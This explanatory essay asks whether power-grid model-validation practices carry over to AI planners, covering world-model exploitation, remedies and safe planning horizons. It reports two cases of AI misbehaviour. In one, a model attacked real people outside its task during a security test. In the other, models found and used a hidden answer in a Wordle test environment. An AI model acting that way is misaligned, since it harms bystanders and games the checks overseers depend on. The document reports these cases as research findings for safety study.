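Nobody has a comparable theory of people or markets, and people change their behavior in response to a system that relies on predicting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites the Lucas critique of 1976, a warning from economics that a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to it. Suppose the town's AI system offers cheap electricity after nine in the evening because few cars charge then. If thousands of owners set their timers to nine, they create a new peak, even though the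 model accurately described the previous year's demand.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A million safe miles are evidence that an automated car is safe, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. When an AI system deals with other AI agents, those agents can change faster than people, perhaps overnight with an update, and may be searching for actions that the system handles badly.

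Most of the facts missing from the blackout models, including those behind structural errors, were recorded in a manual or settings file, but there is no record of how residents will respond to a price they have never seen. The town could learn this from small trials, but the results would become outdated as people adapted.

### Advantages that grid engineers lack

Some narrow AI systems are easier to check than a power grid because they can hand over control whenever conditions leave the range their model covers, while grid operators have to serve customers through every storm. For example, the town could let the system run the battery only when demand is between 20 and 40 MW and there has been no recent voltage dip. The town would then lose the system's help in unusual hours, when it may be most valuable.

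Ordinary actions can combine in ways the model mispredicts, so restricting individual actions is not enough. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data. The final plan still failed on 16 percent of the problems an earlier round had solved, the same share as without the restriction.

Developers can also reset software and try again, whereas nobody can rerun the grid disturbance of August 10, 1996, with a different flow on the line to California. For 256 starting points in each of four tasks, Min and colleagues restored the simulator to exactly the same state and ran 300 different plans. That produced 307,200 outcomes. At ten disturbances a year, the grid would take about 30,000 years to provide as many comparisons. The outcomes are not independent, since 300 plans share each start, but they show what would have happened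 under other choices.

Resetting the copy undoes only what happened inside it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated too (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

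AI can also help build models. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A program that reproduces another program's behavior is in effect a model of it, and testers can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. Checking a model of a battery or a patient requires a physical measurement for each comparison.

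Engineers could also use model exploitation to find errors before deployment. They could let the planner search for the battery schedules that look best in the model, try them on a battery in a laboratory, and correct the model wherever the schedules fail. This might reveal in a week an error that would take years to show up on the town's line. The search would find only errors that the current planner can reach, so engineers would have to repeat it with each stronger planner.

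People could help with some of these repairs. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people two sequences of events generated by the model and asking which is more realistic. They raised the model's accuracy in predicting moves through small mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 percent by concentrating 1,600 such comparisons where it was least certain. The method is meant for obvious mistakes, such as walking through walls, but few people could tell from a simulation that a battery's disconnection threshold was wrong.

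### Remedies for exploitation and their costs

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have a strong reply to the worked example. The planner can judge each plan by its worst result across a set of models. If the set includes the true model, no plan can look safer than it is, however many plans the planner compares.

The drawback of using the set is that plans must be more cautious, as when the town could charge at only 2 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, no finite set covers all of them, but engineers can leave a larger margin when the planner searches more. The table gives the margin that keeps the chance of approving any overload below 1 percent, again with a standard deviation of 1 MW.

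| Schedules compared | Margin below the 50 MW limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 MW |
| 10 | 3.1 MW |
| 1,000 | 4.3 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 MW |

Even for a search through a million schedules, the margin takes up only about 11 percent of the line's capacity, which is acceptable. But it covers only errors of the assumed kind. The battery's disconnection caused a 10 MW error, which a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 MW would not have predicted.

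Another remedy is pessimistic planning, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score:

score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty

Designers often estimate the uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. A larger λ makes the planner more cautious. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such caution limits exploration and makes it harder for a system to handle new situations. For example, if the town's records come mostly from charging at 2 MW, the models' predictions will differ much more at 8 MW than at 2 MW. The planner will then stay near 2 MW and never collect the data that could show which predictions about 8 MW are right. Models trained on the same faulty data can also make the same wrong predictions.

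Designers can also limit how far the system optimizes, by stopping the search early or by letting it plan only a short way ahead. The table compares several remedies on the door task of Tian and colleagues.

| Remedy | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
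| Penalize plans that do not match their own predicted results | 76% |
| Correct the training data and retrain the model | 82–85% |

The 76 percent came from a small network that estimates, from successive predicted states, what the actions between them added up to. The planner then penalizes any plan whose actions add up to something else. This increased planning time by only 0.2 to 3.1 percent in the tasks that were timed, but where exploitation was already rare, one planner's success rate fell from 67 to 52 percent and another's from 100 to 92 percent. Correcting the model worked best but required someone to find the error first.

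Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the imitation game, which made its flaws harder to exploit reliably. The score in the real game rose from 193 to 1,092, but fell to 753 when they added more randomness, because training became too difficult.

A mathematical result indicates how far ahead a system can safely plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a planner can vary its policy continuously, then a world model and reality will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This sounds worse than it is, since the difference may be tiny and the planner may never choose the wrong policy of the pair. The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality cannot disagree about a pair by more than ε each. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, this is guaranteed as long as the planner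 looks ahead no more than

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] steps

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for a single step, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for one that is completely wrong somewhere. Suppose ε is 1 point and each step lasts five minutes.

| Largest error at any step (δ) | Safe planning horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps, or nearly 8½ hours |
| 0.01 | 11 steps, or 55 minutes |
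| 1 | 2 steps, or 10 minutes |

Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. The last row applies to the town, because its model assigns probability 1 to the battery staying connected in a deep dip, when in fact it disconnects. A single structural error can therefore reduce the guaranteed horizon to almost nothing, even if the model is perfect the rest of the time. The formula covers the worst case, so longer plans may still work well.

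Short horizons often work in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual results on one simulated task, and suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step were probably the reason. But a battery controller that looks only 55 minutes ahead cannot save energy at noon for the evening peak, so the town would lose much of the benefit of planning.

### Where the grid's practices carry over

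The applications below run from the one where the grid's practices carry over best to the one where they carry over worst.

| Application | Who could validate the model | When to check it again | How to detect a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Equipment owners, planners and network operators, as now | After equipment changes, disturbances and new versions of the planner | Event playback, meters and trials of the planner's own choices |
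| Software | The owners of the code, and anyone else with access to it | Before every release | Replay in an exact copy |
| Laboratory work | Equipment makers for the machines, scientists for the experiments | After changes in equipment, materials or type of experiment | Instruments and repeated experiments |
| Open-ended assistants | No one for most of the world they affect | Continually, because users and tools keep changing | Complaints and incident reports, since most effects go unmeasured |

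The grid's experience applies most directly to AI systems that control the grid, because the equipment, its owners and many of the instruments stay the same when an AI system takes over dispatch. Engineers would also need to test the schedules that the AI system prefers, since these may put the grid in states it never entered during past disturbances. ARIA's SAGEflex project could eventually supply evidence on this.

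Better tools exist for checking software than for checking the grid, but the grid's practices apply less directly to software. A software owner can often supply the code itself instead of a description, and automatic tests can run after every change. Ammann cites a US military research program, HACMS, in which testers repeatedly attacked formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood the attacks. These advantages are smaller when a program depends on outside services that nobody can copy.

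AI agents also find and exploit flaws in software. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle, with the answer hidden where an agent could find it. Three of the models found and used it, and once a model had done so, it almost always did so again. An agent that exploits a flaw once in testing may therefore exploit it constantly in use, so a low failure rate early in a test is weak evidence of safety.

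Laboratory work falls in the middle because it combines well-understood machines with poorly understood materials. Ammann lists the monitoring and tuning of bioreactors, the tanks in which companies grow cells, among possible applications. Most of the grid's practices would apply there, because a bioreactor has sensors, a manufacturer and a normal operating range, and its operators can repeat a run. The practices would be much harder to apply to designing new molecules, because the aim is to find substances unlike those in the data, where the model has the least support and a high score is most likely to be an error.

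Companies that run open-ended assistants could still copy the grid's rules on reporting incidents and rechecking after a change. Those rules would help them find problems, but would not give them the estimate of the chance of error that a guarantee needs. This is because an assistant's advice may affect someone's health, job or marriage months later, and the company will usually not learn what happened.
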